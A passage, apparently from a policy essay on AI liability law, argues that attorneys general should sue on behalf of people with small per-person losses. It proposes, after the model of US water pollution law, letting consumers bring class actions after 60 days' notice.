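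But the total harm is a poor guide to who needs the state's help. Each boiler family has a claim large enough to interest a lawyer, but the customers with $40 late fees don't. The threshold would work better if it were based on the loss per person. The attorney general could sue for everyone who had lost less than, say, $10,000, and would have to pass the money on to them. People with larger losses would sue for themselves, using whatever the state's investigation had found. Hugging Face would sue for itself unless its costs turned out to be trivial.

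If only officials could sue over small losses, the victims would have no remedy whenever an attorney general declined to act. American water pollution law offers a compromise by letting citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the case in court. An AI statute could let consumers start a class action on the same terms.
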